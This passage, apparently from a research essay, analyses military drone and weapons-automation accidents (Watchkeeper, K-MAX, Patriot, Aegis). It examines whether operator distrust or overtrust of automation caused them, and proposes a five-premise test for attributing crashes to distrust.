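| 15:50:46.3 | 23 ft | Semi-flare, followed immediately by the after-landing routine |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | Aircraft hits the runway, nose 35 degrees down |

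The aircraft was above the glide slope when it reached the connect point, so the computer made a routine adjustment, lowering the nose at up to 12 degrees per second to get down to it. The aircraft was still in the air, but the fast drop registered as a touchdown. Its apparent weight fell as it nosed over, which registered as a bounce, then rose as it levelled out, which registered as the end of the bounce.

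The log records the aircraft's state changing from "approach" to "air jump" and back again. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* is therefore not quite right in reporting that the master override kept the aircraft in "approach". The override prevented the abort that would have cleared the false touchdown, so the aircraft flew on for 57 seconds with its status set to "on ground". It followed the glide slope normally until it reached the height at which that status mattered.

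During that minute the crew could have saved the aircraft by pressing the abort key, which works under the master override and resets the status. But they would have needed to know that the timeout caution could mean the software had wrongly started looking for the runway. They had seen the caution on all three approaches, and it had preceded two harmless go-arounds.

#### What the crew had to go on

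The crew's documents made the use of overrides in cloud look routine. The reference cards included a procedure for landing in low cloud that began with an override, and the panel found that this procedure had become normal practice. Because the procedure existed, the crew expected a good chance of landing at the first attempt. The cards and the technical manual gave different versions of it and were inconsistent about when to use overrides. There was no aircrew manual. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, which it was not, and the Army's formal clearance to fly it set no limits for cloud or visibility on landing.

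From 2013, Thales restricted its own flying at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but it did not tell the ministry's airworthiness authority or the Army crews at Boscombe Down. The restriction was unrelated to the touchdown fault, but if the Army had adopted it, WK006 would probably not have flown that day.

The limited set of overrides also pushed the crew towards the most powerful one. They had already cancelled the ground-proximity abort, as their cards instructed, but the timer still stopped the landing. The timer had no override of its own, so the crew could force a landing only with the master override, which also cancelled the other 19 checks.

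#### Whether the crew had to land

The Defence Safety Authority panel judged that the crew had chosen the master override too early, and the fuel figures support that view. WK006 took off with 79 kilograms of fuel and burned about 6 an hour. After nearly five hours, it should have had enough left to fly for about seven more hours and keep a reserve for landing. Nobody called the weather office or sought advice from Thales. Reaper crews in the Royal Air Force routinely consult their commanders and industry before deciding how to handle a problem.

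The crew felt more pressure than the circumstances justified. Their landing slot ended at 16:00, but no other aircraft was due to use the airfield, so the controllers would probably have extended the slot. Nothing on the radio recordings supports the crew's belief that the repeated approaches were beginning to irritate the controllers. Their duty period did not end until about 19:00.

The approaching darkness was a better reason to hurry. Sunset was at 16:43, and neither the crew nor the ground team was used to landing Watchkeeper at night.

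If the crew had left the master override off, the third approach would almost certainly have ended like the second, with an abort about three seconds after the connect point, because the log records when the timer expired. It is less clear what would have happened over the next few hours. Conditions had improved slightly by 16:50, but the cloud base had risen only to about 200 feet, still below the connect point, so the same false readings could have kept interrupting the approach until the weather cleared or fuel ran low. The crew might have improved their chances by moving the last waypoints so that the aircraft arrived on the glide slope and did not need to drop its nose. The panel suggested this afterwards, but the crew had no reason to think of it because nobody had told them how the touchdown test worked.

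#### What the inquiry found

The panel identified three causal factors: the use of laser readings at the connect point, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. Selecting the master override was one of 11 contributory factors. The others included the decision to fly with low cloud forecast, the repeated attempts to land in it, poor documents, and the authorising officer's lack of training for the role.

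WK006's computer started using the lasers at about 110 metres, which is hard to defend because their manufacturer gave them an effective range of up to 50 metres and a maximum of 80. At that height they were unlikely to measure the ground at all. The software should easily have rejected a reading of less than 1 metre, because the pressure and satellite readings both showed the aircraft to be far higher, but it did not compare the laser reading with them.

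### WK050: an engine cut during a go-around

The third crash involved a different kind of override and the opposite error in the touchdown software. On 13 June 2018, WK050 was on a test flight at West Wales Airport. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, which reproduces a BBC story, gives the official report's sequence of events. The aircraft landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered right. The computer failed to register the touchdown and automatically aborted the landing near the end of the runway. The engine powered up and the aircraft climbed away.

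The pilot cut WK050's engine at 40 feet. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the point where it had landed. It came down less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

The report gave the cause as "the pressing of the engine cut". It stated that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around, and they could then have commanded another approach.

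This is the clearest of the three counterfactuals, because the aircraft had power and was already climbing, as it needed to. The same computer had just failed to detect a real landing, so some caution about what it would have done next is reasonable, but a go-around does not depend on detecting the runway. A crew that selects the master override can still abort. Cutting the engine took away that option and all others, because a Watchkeeper without power at 40 feet has to come down almost at once.

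The automation was partly at fault, because it put the aircraft down in the wrong place and then failed to register the landing. Lowering the threshold in this kind of touchdown test makes the software less likely to miss a gentle landing, but more likely to mistake a gust or a sharp manoeuvre for a landing, as happened with WK031 and WK006. Still, the go-around was the right response to the computer's error, and it was working when the pilot stopped it.

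The BBC does not explain why the pilot cut the engine or what training the crew had in automatic go-arounds. The pilot may have been reacting to events a few seconds earlier. From the control station, an aircraft that has landed, swerved and then accelerated towards the end of the runway could easily look out of control. Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes, so cutting the engine would be a natural way to try to stop it while it was still rolling. If that was the pilot's reasoning, the decision came only a few seconds too late. But the pilot may instead have misread the display or judged that the climb would fail.

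The Ministry of Defence handled this crash through a non-statutory inquiry and released the report only after a freedom-of-information request. In its covering letter, the ministry said it had removed some material to protect personal data, relations with other countries and a contractor's commercial interests (Ministry of Defence, 2019). The commercial deletions covered technical details of the system and its processes, which an outsider would need to judge how well the automation had been working.

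### Flawed software and poorly informed crews

One could blame the WK031 and WK006 crashes on either the software or the crews. The case against the software is that it put a flyable aircraft into a dive. It followed its specification at every step, as the WK006 panel confirmed by comparing the log with the written rules, but the specification produced behaviour that nobody wanted. An operator who pressed the master override could reasonably have expected the aircraft to keep trying to land, not to carry out its after-landing routine in the air.

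The argument against the crews is that the software's errors were survivable until the crews removed the protection. WK006's software had made essentially the same error on the second approach as it did before the crash, and the aircraft had flown away undamaged. After two aborts, the crew prevented a third without finding out why the computer had aborted.

Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, placed much of the responsibility at levels above the crew. He accepted that the crew had lacked understanding of the system and that supervision had been weak, but called the weather rules and documents "woefully inadequate". The officer supervising flying that day was not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the trouble only when the aircraft crashed. Garwood thought such failures to understand and pass on weather limits would have been unlikely with a crewed aircraft.

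The crews could hardly have learned how the landing logic worked, because the people above them did not know either. The WK006 panel had the manufacturers' help and access to the software's specification, but Garwood wrote that it still could not tell whether other conditions might trigger a false touchdown. The next inquiries suggested that little had changed. Janes reports that Lieutenant General Felton, commenting on one of the two Watchkeepers lost over Cardigan Bay in 2017, found that both the ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system.

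On balance, the software and the organisations behind it deserve more of the blame for WK006 than the crew do. The crew decided hastily when they had hours of fuel left, but the ministry and Thales had known about the false-touchdown fault for months and had not fixed it. On the published evidence, the crew deserve a larger share of the blame for WK050, because the automation had recovered from its own error before the pilot intervened.

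The official findings are a poor guide to how much each override mattered. The WK006 panel classed the master override as contributory, while the WK050 report listed the engine cut as the cause, although both aircraft would have gone around safely if their crews had not intervened. The difference makes some sense under the British definition, in which a causal factor must lead directly to the accident. The engine cut brought WK050 down by itself, whereas the master override allowed a software fault to bring down WK006. Both overrides would probably count as causes under the U.S. Air Force's test, which covers any factor without which the mishap could not have occurred. A search of British reports for overrides listed as causal would find WK050 but miss WK006.

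### What became of the fleet

By mid-2019 five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers had crashed. WK006 was lost in Wiltshire, although the BBC story placed all five crashes in mid Wales. According to Janes, the reports on the three most recent losses recommended more than 50 modifications to the aircraft, as well as changes to flight procedures. Thales said in 2019 that it had dealt with the vast majority of the recommendations from the WK050 report. In November 2024 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that the Army would retire its remaining Watchkeepers from March 2025.

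## When distrust can be called the cause

All three Watchkeeper crews overrode the automation, but their actions alone do not show that they distrusted it. A crew can cancel an automatic function because they expect it to fail, or simply because a reference card tells them to. The claim that distrust destroyed an aircraft, and that a fault in the automation did not, has five premises:

1. The automation was working correctly.
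2. The operator overrode it.
3. The override made the outcome worse.
4. The operator acted from distrust, meaning an expectation that the automation would act wrongly.
5. The distrust was unwarranted.

The claim fails if any of its five premises is false, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. An investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33 per cent sure of the whole claim (0.8⁵).

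### What each premise requires

Automation can do what its designers specified and still be wrong. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, explains why a Global Hawk tried to taxi at 155 knots. The planning software inserted that speed, which was meant for descents, whenever the heights of two consecutive waypoints differed by more than a set amount. Its developers had not expected this to happen on a taxi route. Williams writes that the automation performed "as designed but not as anticipated". A crew would have been right to distrust the plan and stop the aircraft.

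"Working correctly" must therefore mean that the function the operator overrode was doing what the flight needed. A Watchkeeper can fail to detect its own landing and then carry out a go-around properly.

An operator overrides automation that is already acting or about to act. Leaving it switched off is a different decision, even if distrust is the reason for both. Some operators have no means of overriding it. Helios, a very light experimental aircraft built for long, high-altitude flights, broke up in turbulence during a test in 2003. According to the accident report that Williams quotes, its control panel accepted only autopilot-type commands. The pilot could not have taken direct control of the aircraft's attitude, even if they had distrusted the autopilot.

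The override made things worse only if the automation would have done better left alone. Investigators can sometimes find this out from a computer log or by running a simulation.

Motive is harder to establish. Distrust caused an override only if the operator distrusted the function they overrode and overrode it for that reason. An operator can distrust one sensor and trust everything else on the aircraft. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot may still cancel a landing because there is a vehicle on the runway.

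Distrust can be warranted even when the automation would have worked. Suppose an automatic landing system crashes the aircraft one time in ten in heavy rain. An operator who knows this is right to distrust it in those conditions, even on the nine landings in ten that would have gone well.

### Who has made the claim

Three researchers at U.S. Air Force and Army laboratories make the most direct claim that distrust is the cause. In a set of slides titled *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) state that in many cases "human distrust of automation is the killer". They give two examples, the 2015 crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter and the long delay in fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Two examples are not enough to support "many cases",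 and both involve aircraft with pilots on board rather than drones.

The F-16 example is good evidence that pilots can distrust a useful system. According to Brill and colleagues, the system had been in development since at least 1983 and met "fierce resistance" from pilots. But those pilots did not override it. If their resistance led to deaths, it did so by keeping the system out of the aircraft. The slides give no estimate of how many pilots an earlier installation would have saved, or of how much of the delay was due to ordinary engineering problems.

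The slides also include a diagram from a 2004 paper by Lee and See that labels too little trust "inefficient" and too much trust "error". "Inefficient" is a milder description of distrust than the one in the presentation's title.

The slides give no percentage for mishaps caused by distrust. Their only percentage attributes about 33 per cent of aviation mishaps to spatial disorientation (a false sense of the aircraft's position or movement) and loss of situation awareness. Even figures for disorientation vary widely between surveys. *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* explains that investigators may have to infer it from circumstantial evidence, such as the weather and the manoeuvre the pilot was attempting, which leaves room for bias. Distrust is probably even harder to infer, because the weather and flight path are weak evidence of whether a pilot trusted the autopilot.

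The evidence on autonomous aircraft in service is thinner. The main studies of military drone accidents have no category for an individual's distrust of automation. Under the Army scheme that Koch uses, an analyst would probably record an operator's distrust as an individual failure. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that both too much and too little trust can contribute to safety violations, but its example is a self-driving car crash involving too much trust.

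Military officials worry about distrust. Cox's *The Army Wants Autonomous Aviation Tech. But Do Pilots Trust It?* quotes Patrick Mason, an Army aviation official, who expected trust in autonomy to be "a challenge" with "a huge psychological component". Mason was talking about whether soldiers would accept future systems, not explaining past crashes. No public dataset shows what percentage of autonomous aircraft were lost because operators distrusted working automation.

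### Other reasons for the same override

An operator who overrides working automation may be confused about what the aircraft is doing, following a habit from crewed flying, using an approved workaround or trying to avoid blame. The remarks in this table are invented:

| Reason | What a recording might contain | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | "It's going to misread the runway" | The operator had reported doubts before the flight |
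| Confusion | "Why is it doing that?" | The display did not show which mode was active |
| Habit | Nothing, because the operator acts at once | The action would have been right in the operator's previous aircraft |
| Approved workaround | "The card says to use the override" | Other crews do the same in the same conditions |
| Fear of blame | "They'll blame us if we just sit here" | Operators intervene more often when a supervisor is present |

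In flight data, confusion can look much like distrust. Australian Aviation's *Drone pilots warned to expect the 'unexpected' with UAVs* (2022) describes a commercial drone whose pilot, according to Australian investigators, had not properly switched off its automatic mode. When the pilot opened the throttle to taxi back to the hangar, the software treated this as an aborted landing, increased the throttle to maximum and overrode the pilot's attempts to reduce it. Someone reading only the throttle commands might think the pilot was determined to defeat the automation.

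Habits carried over from crewed flying are an unlikely explanation for the master override on WK006. According to the Defence Safety Authority report, the pilot had about 178 hours in crewed aircraft, but the captain and payload operator had come to drones from army jobs outside aviation and had each worked with them for a decade or more. Those two would have had few such habits.

An approved workaround can involve distrust even if the crew has none. Watchkeeper's flying documents included one called "Known Problems and Workarounds". The people who wrote the low-cloud procedure had already decided not to trust the ground-proximity warning in those conditions, so a crew could follow the procedure without having any opinion of the warning.

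Fear of blame affects what operators say after a crash as well as how they fly. An operator may claim distrust that they did not feel, because "I thought the autopilot was failing" sounds better than "I forgot which mode it was in". An operator who did distrust the automation may keep quiet if the squadron's official view is that it works.

Voice recordings are therefore especially valuable, because they capture what the crew said before they knew how the flight would end. Few drone losses produce as much evidence about what people were thinking as the loss of WK006. The panel had recordings of the approaches and the crash, and it also recorded its interviews with witnesses. A Royal Air Force aviation psychologist sat in on the first interviews with the crew, the authorising officer and the flying supervisor.

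Comparing crews can help show whether they override the automation out of distrust or because procedure tells them to. If every crew selects the same override in cloud, it is probably because of the reference cards. Distrust is more plausible if only crews who have seen the autopilot dive take control early, and they stop once engineers have fixed and explained the fault.

Flight tests are better than accident files for finding such patterns, because researchers can also observe the flights that go well. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) studies people's behaviour during tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a crew. It draws on a model in which an operator's trust rises and falls, and how far that trust is from a threshold affects how the operator deals with the system. If that model is right, an interview about an operator's general attitude may miss these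 changes, since an operator could trust the automation at the start of an approach and stop trusting it two minutes later.

### The test applied to Watchkeeper

In this table, "shown" means a log or an official finding establishes the premise. "Inferred" means the evidence makes the premise likely but does not establish it. "Absent" means the published evidence contradicts the premise or does not address it.

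| Premise | WK031 (2014) | WK006 (2015) | WK050 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation working correctly | Absent: it registered a landing in mid-air | Absent: it registered a landing at 325 feet, although its abort timer worked | Shown for the go-around, although the computer had just missed a landing |
| Operator overrode it | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Override made the outcome worse | Inferred: the aircraft would probably have aborted, but with a storm coming | Shown for that approach | Shown |
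| Operator acted from distrust | Shown: the crew doubted the laser altimeters | Inferred: the crew probably expected another needless abort | Absent: no published motive |
| Distrust was unwarranted | Absent: the lasers did misread | Absent: false readings had triggered the aborts | Absent: nobody can judge an unknown expectation |

None of the crashes meets all five premises. The best evidence of distrust comes from WK031, where the distrust was justified. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* quotes the inquiry's finding that the crew acted "because of their concerns about laser altimeter performance over a wet runway". Their mistake was to rely too much on the rest of the landing software. They cancelled its safeguards but still depended on it to detect when the aircraft had landed.

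The evidence on WK006 is more ambiguous. The crew selected the master override to stop the aircraft aborting again, so they probably no longer believed the aborts were necessary. That is distrust of one safeguard, but forcing a landing through cloud below 100 feet would have taken considerable confidence in the landing system.

The crew may also have been confused. They repeated the landing command after the first abort, which suggests that they did not know why the aircraft had broken off its approach. They chose the master override after talking to the authorising officer, who had flown Watchkeeper for 435 hours, more than four times as long as the captain. The override therefore looks more like a poorly informed group decision than one person's prejudice against automation.

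WK050 comes closest to meeting the mechanical part of the test, because the official report quoted by UAS Vision found that the go-around would have succeeded. The published account is consistent with the pilot either doubting that the aircraft would climb away or thinking it was still on the runway, which would be confusion rather than distrust. If the pilot had told investigators about such a doubt, this could be a case of distrust, although someone would still have to decide how much doubt was reasonable after the computer had missed a landing.

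### The 2015 Black Hawk crash

The helicopter that Brill and colleagues cite belonged to the Louisiana Army National Guard. It crashed into Santa Rosa Sound in Florida on the night of 10 March 2015 (the slides give the month as June), killing four Guard soldiers and seven Marines.

Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015) draws on the official investigation. The mission briefings required a cloud ceiling of at least 1,000 feet and visibility of three miles, but one witness said the pilot had heard, roughly an hour before take-off, that the ceiling was below 200 feet. About 15 seconds after reaching the water, the pilot announced a turn back to the east while the helicopter was turning north. The helicopter then climbed and dropped rapidly, flew backwards and spun. The pilot handed control to the co-pilot, who was also disoriented. About 17 seconds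 before impact, the co-pilot suggested using the autopilot, but it did not work because the helicopter was already "outside the required flight parameters".

Brill and colleagues write that the crew set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. They then ask, "Why the reluctance to use automation?" They do not answer that question in the slides, and in asking it they assume that the crew were reluctant.

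The autopilot was probably working, since investigators concluded that the helicopter's state, not a fault, kept it from engaging. The crew were late in trying to switch it on, but they did not override it. Engaging it earlier might well have saved them, although neither the slides nor the newspaper describes a simulation or calculation to show this.

The evidence for distrust is weaker still. The crew set up the automatic hover, which suggests that they intended to use it. Disorientation could explain the delay, because a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft is turning the wrong way has no obvious reason to ask for help. Inexperience could also explain it. The pilot had more than 6,100 flight hours but only about 358 in this model, and the co-pilot had flown it with night-vision goggles for 13 hours.

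The investigators recommended refresher training on weather-briefing rules, spatial disorientation and crew coordination. None of these recommendations concerned trust in automation. The investigators thought overconfidence in the pilot had kept other crew members from challenging the decision to fly. Without new evidence about what the crew thought of the autopilot, the crash does not support the claim that distrust of automation causes fatal crashes.

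### Blaming the operator for the designer's mistake

A serious objection to calling distrust the cause is that it can shift blame from a system's designers to the operator who doubted it. Operators often have good reasons for their doubts, as the WK031 and WK006 crews did. If the inquiries had named distrust as the cause, the obvious remedy would have been to persuade crews to trust the landing system, even though its software could still register a landing in mid-air. Such a finding would also suit a manufacturer, because persuading operators is usually cheaper than rewriting flight software.

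Distrust may be a cause without being the operator's fault, and identifying it can help designers. Brill and colleagues attribute the eventual acceptance of the F-16 system partly to its transparency and repeated rounds of design. Suppose a pilot cancels a sound go-around because the screen does not clearly show that the aircraft is climbing. An investigator who records what the pilot expected, and why, gives the designers a reason to change the screen.

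This reply is good, but only if investigators apply the whole test. Anyone who finds an override before a crash and assumes the remaining premises will blame operators for faulty machines. The objection is right about WK031 and WK006, because the landing software was defective and calling the cause "distrust" would be misleading. The reply is stronger for WK050, because the go-around was working and knowing why the pilot stopped it could help prevent another crash.

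### Overrides that never reach the accident record

Accident files also give a distorted picture of how overrides turn out. When an operator overrides failing automation and lands safely, there is usually no damage and so no mishap to investigate. Needless overrides that do no harm are missing from the files for the same reason.

In a hypothetical fleet, operators override the automatic landing system 100 times in a year. In 20 cases, the system would have crashed the aircraft, and the operator lands it safely. In 75, the system would have landed safely, and the operator does too. In the other 5, the system would have landed safely, but the operator crashes. Overriding therefore prevents 20 crashes and causes 5, but the mishap record contains only the 5 crashes, all of which followed an override of working automation. An analyst who relied on that record would conclude that operators should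 leave the system alone, but if they had, the fleet would have lost 20 aircraft instead of 5.

Cases where automation saved an aircraft are easier to find than cases where a pilot saved one from its automation. Brill and colleagues report four confirmed "saves" by the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Chris Van Buiten, a vice-president at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, said at the event Cox covered that it took about six saves to win over F-16 pilots. Neither source counts the aircraft that pilots saved from automation. Comparing the system's saves with operators' crashes would make automation look better than it is.

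Some of the missing information probably exists. British forces file occurrence reports on incidents less serious than accidents, and the WK006 panel had access to earlier reports. Watchkeeper's ground computer logged the master override to the second, at 15:45:40. If the Army kept such logs from ordinary flights, analysts could count how often crews used each override and how those landings ended. They could then compare the safe landings with the crashes, though they would still need to work out what the aircraft would have done without the override.

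## The opposite error: trusting the automation too long

Operators can also lose an aircraft by leaving the automation in control while it is going wrong. Overtrust means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants. One form of it is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how this bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

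Inattention and lack of time can look just like overtrust in flight data. Suppose three drones on automatic approaches are each descending towards a line of trees. The first operator sees the trees but expects the autopilot to level off, which is overtrust. The second is typing a message and never sees them, which is inattention. The third sees them and immediately distrusts the autopilot, but the drone is a second from impact and a command takes longer than that to arrive. All three drones hit the trees, and none of the logs contains a command from the operator. Teaching operators where the autopilot fails might have helped the first. The second needed an alarm or fewer tasks, and only better software could have saved the third drone.

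Overtrust and inattention overlap because people tend to stop watching a machine they trust. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) attributes both poor monitoring and uncritical acceptance of a machine's recommendations to automation bias.

### The K-MAX crash in Afghanistan

K-MAX is a cargo helicopter that carries its load in a net slung underneath. Kaman Aerospace built it as a piloted helicopter for logging, and later worked with Lockheed Martin on a version that could fly itself. The Marine Corps began using that version in Afghanistan in 2011 so that fewer supplies had to go by road. The crews had some reason to trust it. By June 2013 it had made hundreds of deliveries, and NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft procurement command, had published *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system 'reliable'*.

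On the evening of 5 June 2013, a K-MAX set out with about 2,000 pounds of food for a small outpost. A Marine lieutenant commanded the mission, and Lockheed contractors operated the helicopter remotely. The crew expected a 15 mph headwind near the landing zone, but the wind was behind the helicopter, according to UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, which reproduces a Washington Post account of the Marine Corps investigation.

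A slow-moving aircraft handles very differently in a tailwind than in a headwind. If a helicopter approaches at 20 mph over the ground into a 15 mph headwind, air flows past it at 35 mph, which helps the tail hold it straight. With a 15 mph tailwind, the flow is only 5 mph, and a gust from behind can easily push the tail round.

The K-MAX became unsteady and its load began to swing. The crew tried to use the "weathervane" effect, in which the wind turns a helicopter until its nose points upwind, but could not regain control. The swinging grew worse until it brought the helicopter down on the landing zone, where its tail caught fire. Nobody was hurt. The helicopter was worth $11.1 million.

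The investigators concluded that the mishap was preventable and that the pilots had not intervened quickly enough. They also found that the helicopter could not have recovered without human help, partly because of its "insufficient programming". People near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the pilots that the helicopter was out of control.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the whole delay. The swing built up, and a hanging load swings slowly. The time for one full swing is roughly:

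period = 2π × √(length of line ÷ acceleration due to gravity)

A load on a 15-metre line, for example, takes about eight seconds to swing back and forth once. If the swinging grew over five or six cycles, the crew had most of a minute to intervene.

It is harder to tell whether the crew overtrusted the automation. They may have seen the load's swing and expected the helicopter to damp it, or they may not have realised how bad it was, since they were at another base and nobody at the landing zone warned them. The investigators recommended better communication with observers on the ground and training in how to respond to a swinging load. Those measures would help a crew that lacked information and practice at least as much as one that trusted the software too much.

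### How "pilot error" was ruled out and then found

Soon after the crash, before investigators had found a cause, Marine spokesman Captain Matthew Beers ruled out pilot error. According to a news story reposted by Asian Defence News (2013), his reason was that the helicopter had been delivering cargo in autonomous mode, without input from a pilot.

Others repeated this reasoning. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) went further and questioned the safety of flying "without the benefit of a human pilot in the loop to intervene", although the K-MAX had a crew who could intervene, and their delay in doing so became the main finding. Christian Fighter Pilot's blog post *Unmanned Helo Crashes in Afghanistan. Not Pilot Error* notes that editors later removed the spokesman's conclusion from news reports.

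Beers treated pilot error as something a pilot does with the controls, which would make it impossible while the aircraft flies itself. But the crew of an autonomous aircraft are there mainly to notice trouble and step in, so many of the mistakes they can make are failures to act. The K-MAX crew made this kind of mistake when they waited too long to act, although the crew of Watchkeeper WK050 would have saved their aircraft by doing nothing.

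The definition of operator error also affects the statistics. If an air force counted only wrong control inputs, its rate of operator error would fall as it automated more of its flying, even if its crews supervised the automation no better than before.

The investigators' finding that the K-MAX crash was "preventable" could lead a reader who sees only that word to overlook the software. A person who steps in early enough can prevent almost any automation failure that unfolds slowly, and K-MAX could not cope with a tailwind well within the range of ordinary weather. An accurate record of this crash would include both the late intervention and the limits of the programming.

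### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The evidence about what operators believed is better for two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when U.S. Army Patriot missile batteries hit a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Both aircraft were crewed, and the automation was directing missiles at them rather than flying them. But like a drone crew, the Patriot operators had to decide whether to accept the computer's output, and investigators published a good deal about how the Army had trained them to make that decision.

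John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but became much more confident in it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

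#### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the criteria a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), considered those criteria far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when the battery needed to recognise only those Iraq might fire.

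The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's identification equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

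The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot, according to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the British inquiry's words, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

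The crew were therefore paying attention and had some time to think. They also checked for a transponder reply, but this was a poor test because neither an aircraft with a broken transponder nor an enemy missile would reply. To the crew, waiting seemed likely to get them killed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The crew did trust the automation too much, but they had learned to do so in training, and the overtrust was mostly the Army's.

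#### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it fired at anything. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley writes that on 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found an F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

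Official accounts differ. According to the U.S. Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". Hawley's own 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified and does not mention a false track.

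The Center for Naval Analyses account describes a clear case of automation bias. In Hawley's later account, the director did not mean to fire and had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in. The director was confused about the automation, though by then people had already accepted a false track.

Central Command found that the crews became more confident because their reports agreed. But that agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries running similar software can make the same mistake for the same reason, just as rain blocked both of Watchkeeper WK042's airspeed probes.

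An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. Central Command later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

### What Hawley blames

In a 2007 analysis, Hawley put most of the blame on decisions the Army made years before the war. Designers had automated Patriot without working out which tasks would be left for people, or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and train them with "rote drills", so they became good at the routine but had little practice in judging whether the computer was right.

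The Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" (quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, so these conclusions support a position he already held. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a separate panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in a review it finished in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed the Army. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks.

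Iraq's attacks were light. In 30 days, American Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which were shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, so the loss rate was one in 20,500 sorties, but 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, that share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2 per cent. The software would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles, but an operator who saw a missile warning would have had much more reason to believe it.

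This arithmetic is simplified, because Patriot batteries detected some flights many times and others not at all. It still shows that to judge how far to trust a warning, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area as well as the software's error rate.

According to Brookings, Army crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they usually still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The manual-mode rule might not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

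### The Navy's Aegis

The U.S. Navy's Aegis system protects ships much as Patriot protects troops on land. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify them automatically, and can fire without a human command if its crew have set it to. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the Army and Navy governed similar automation very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic functions, such as one that identifies contacts within a chosen area and another that fires at threats meeting set conditions. Several sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the identification equipment might not be working.

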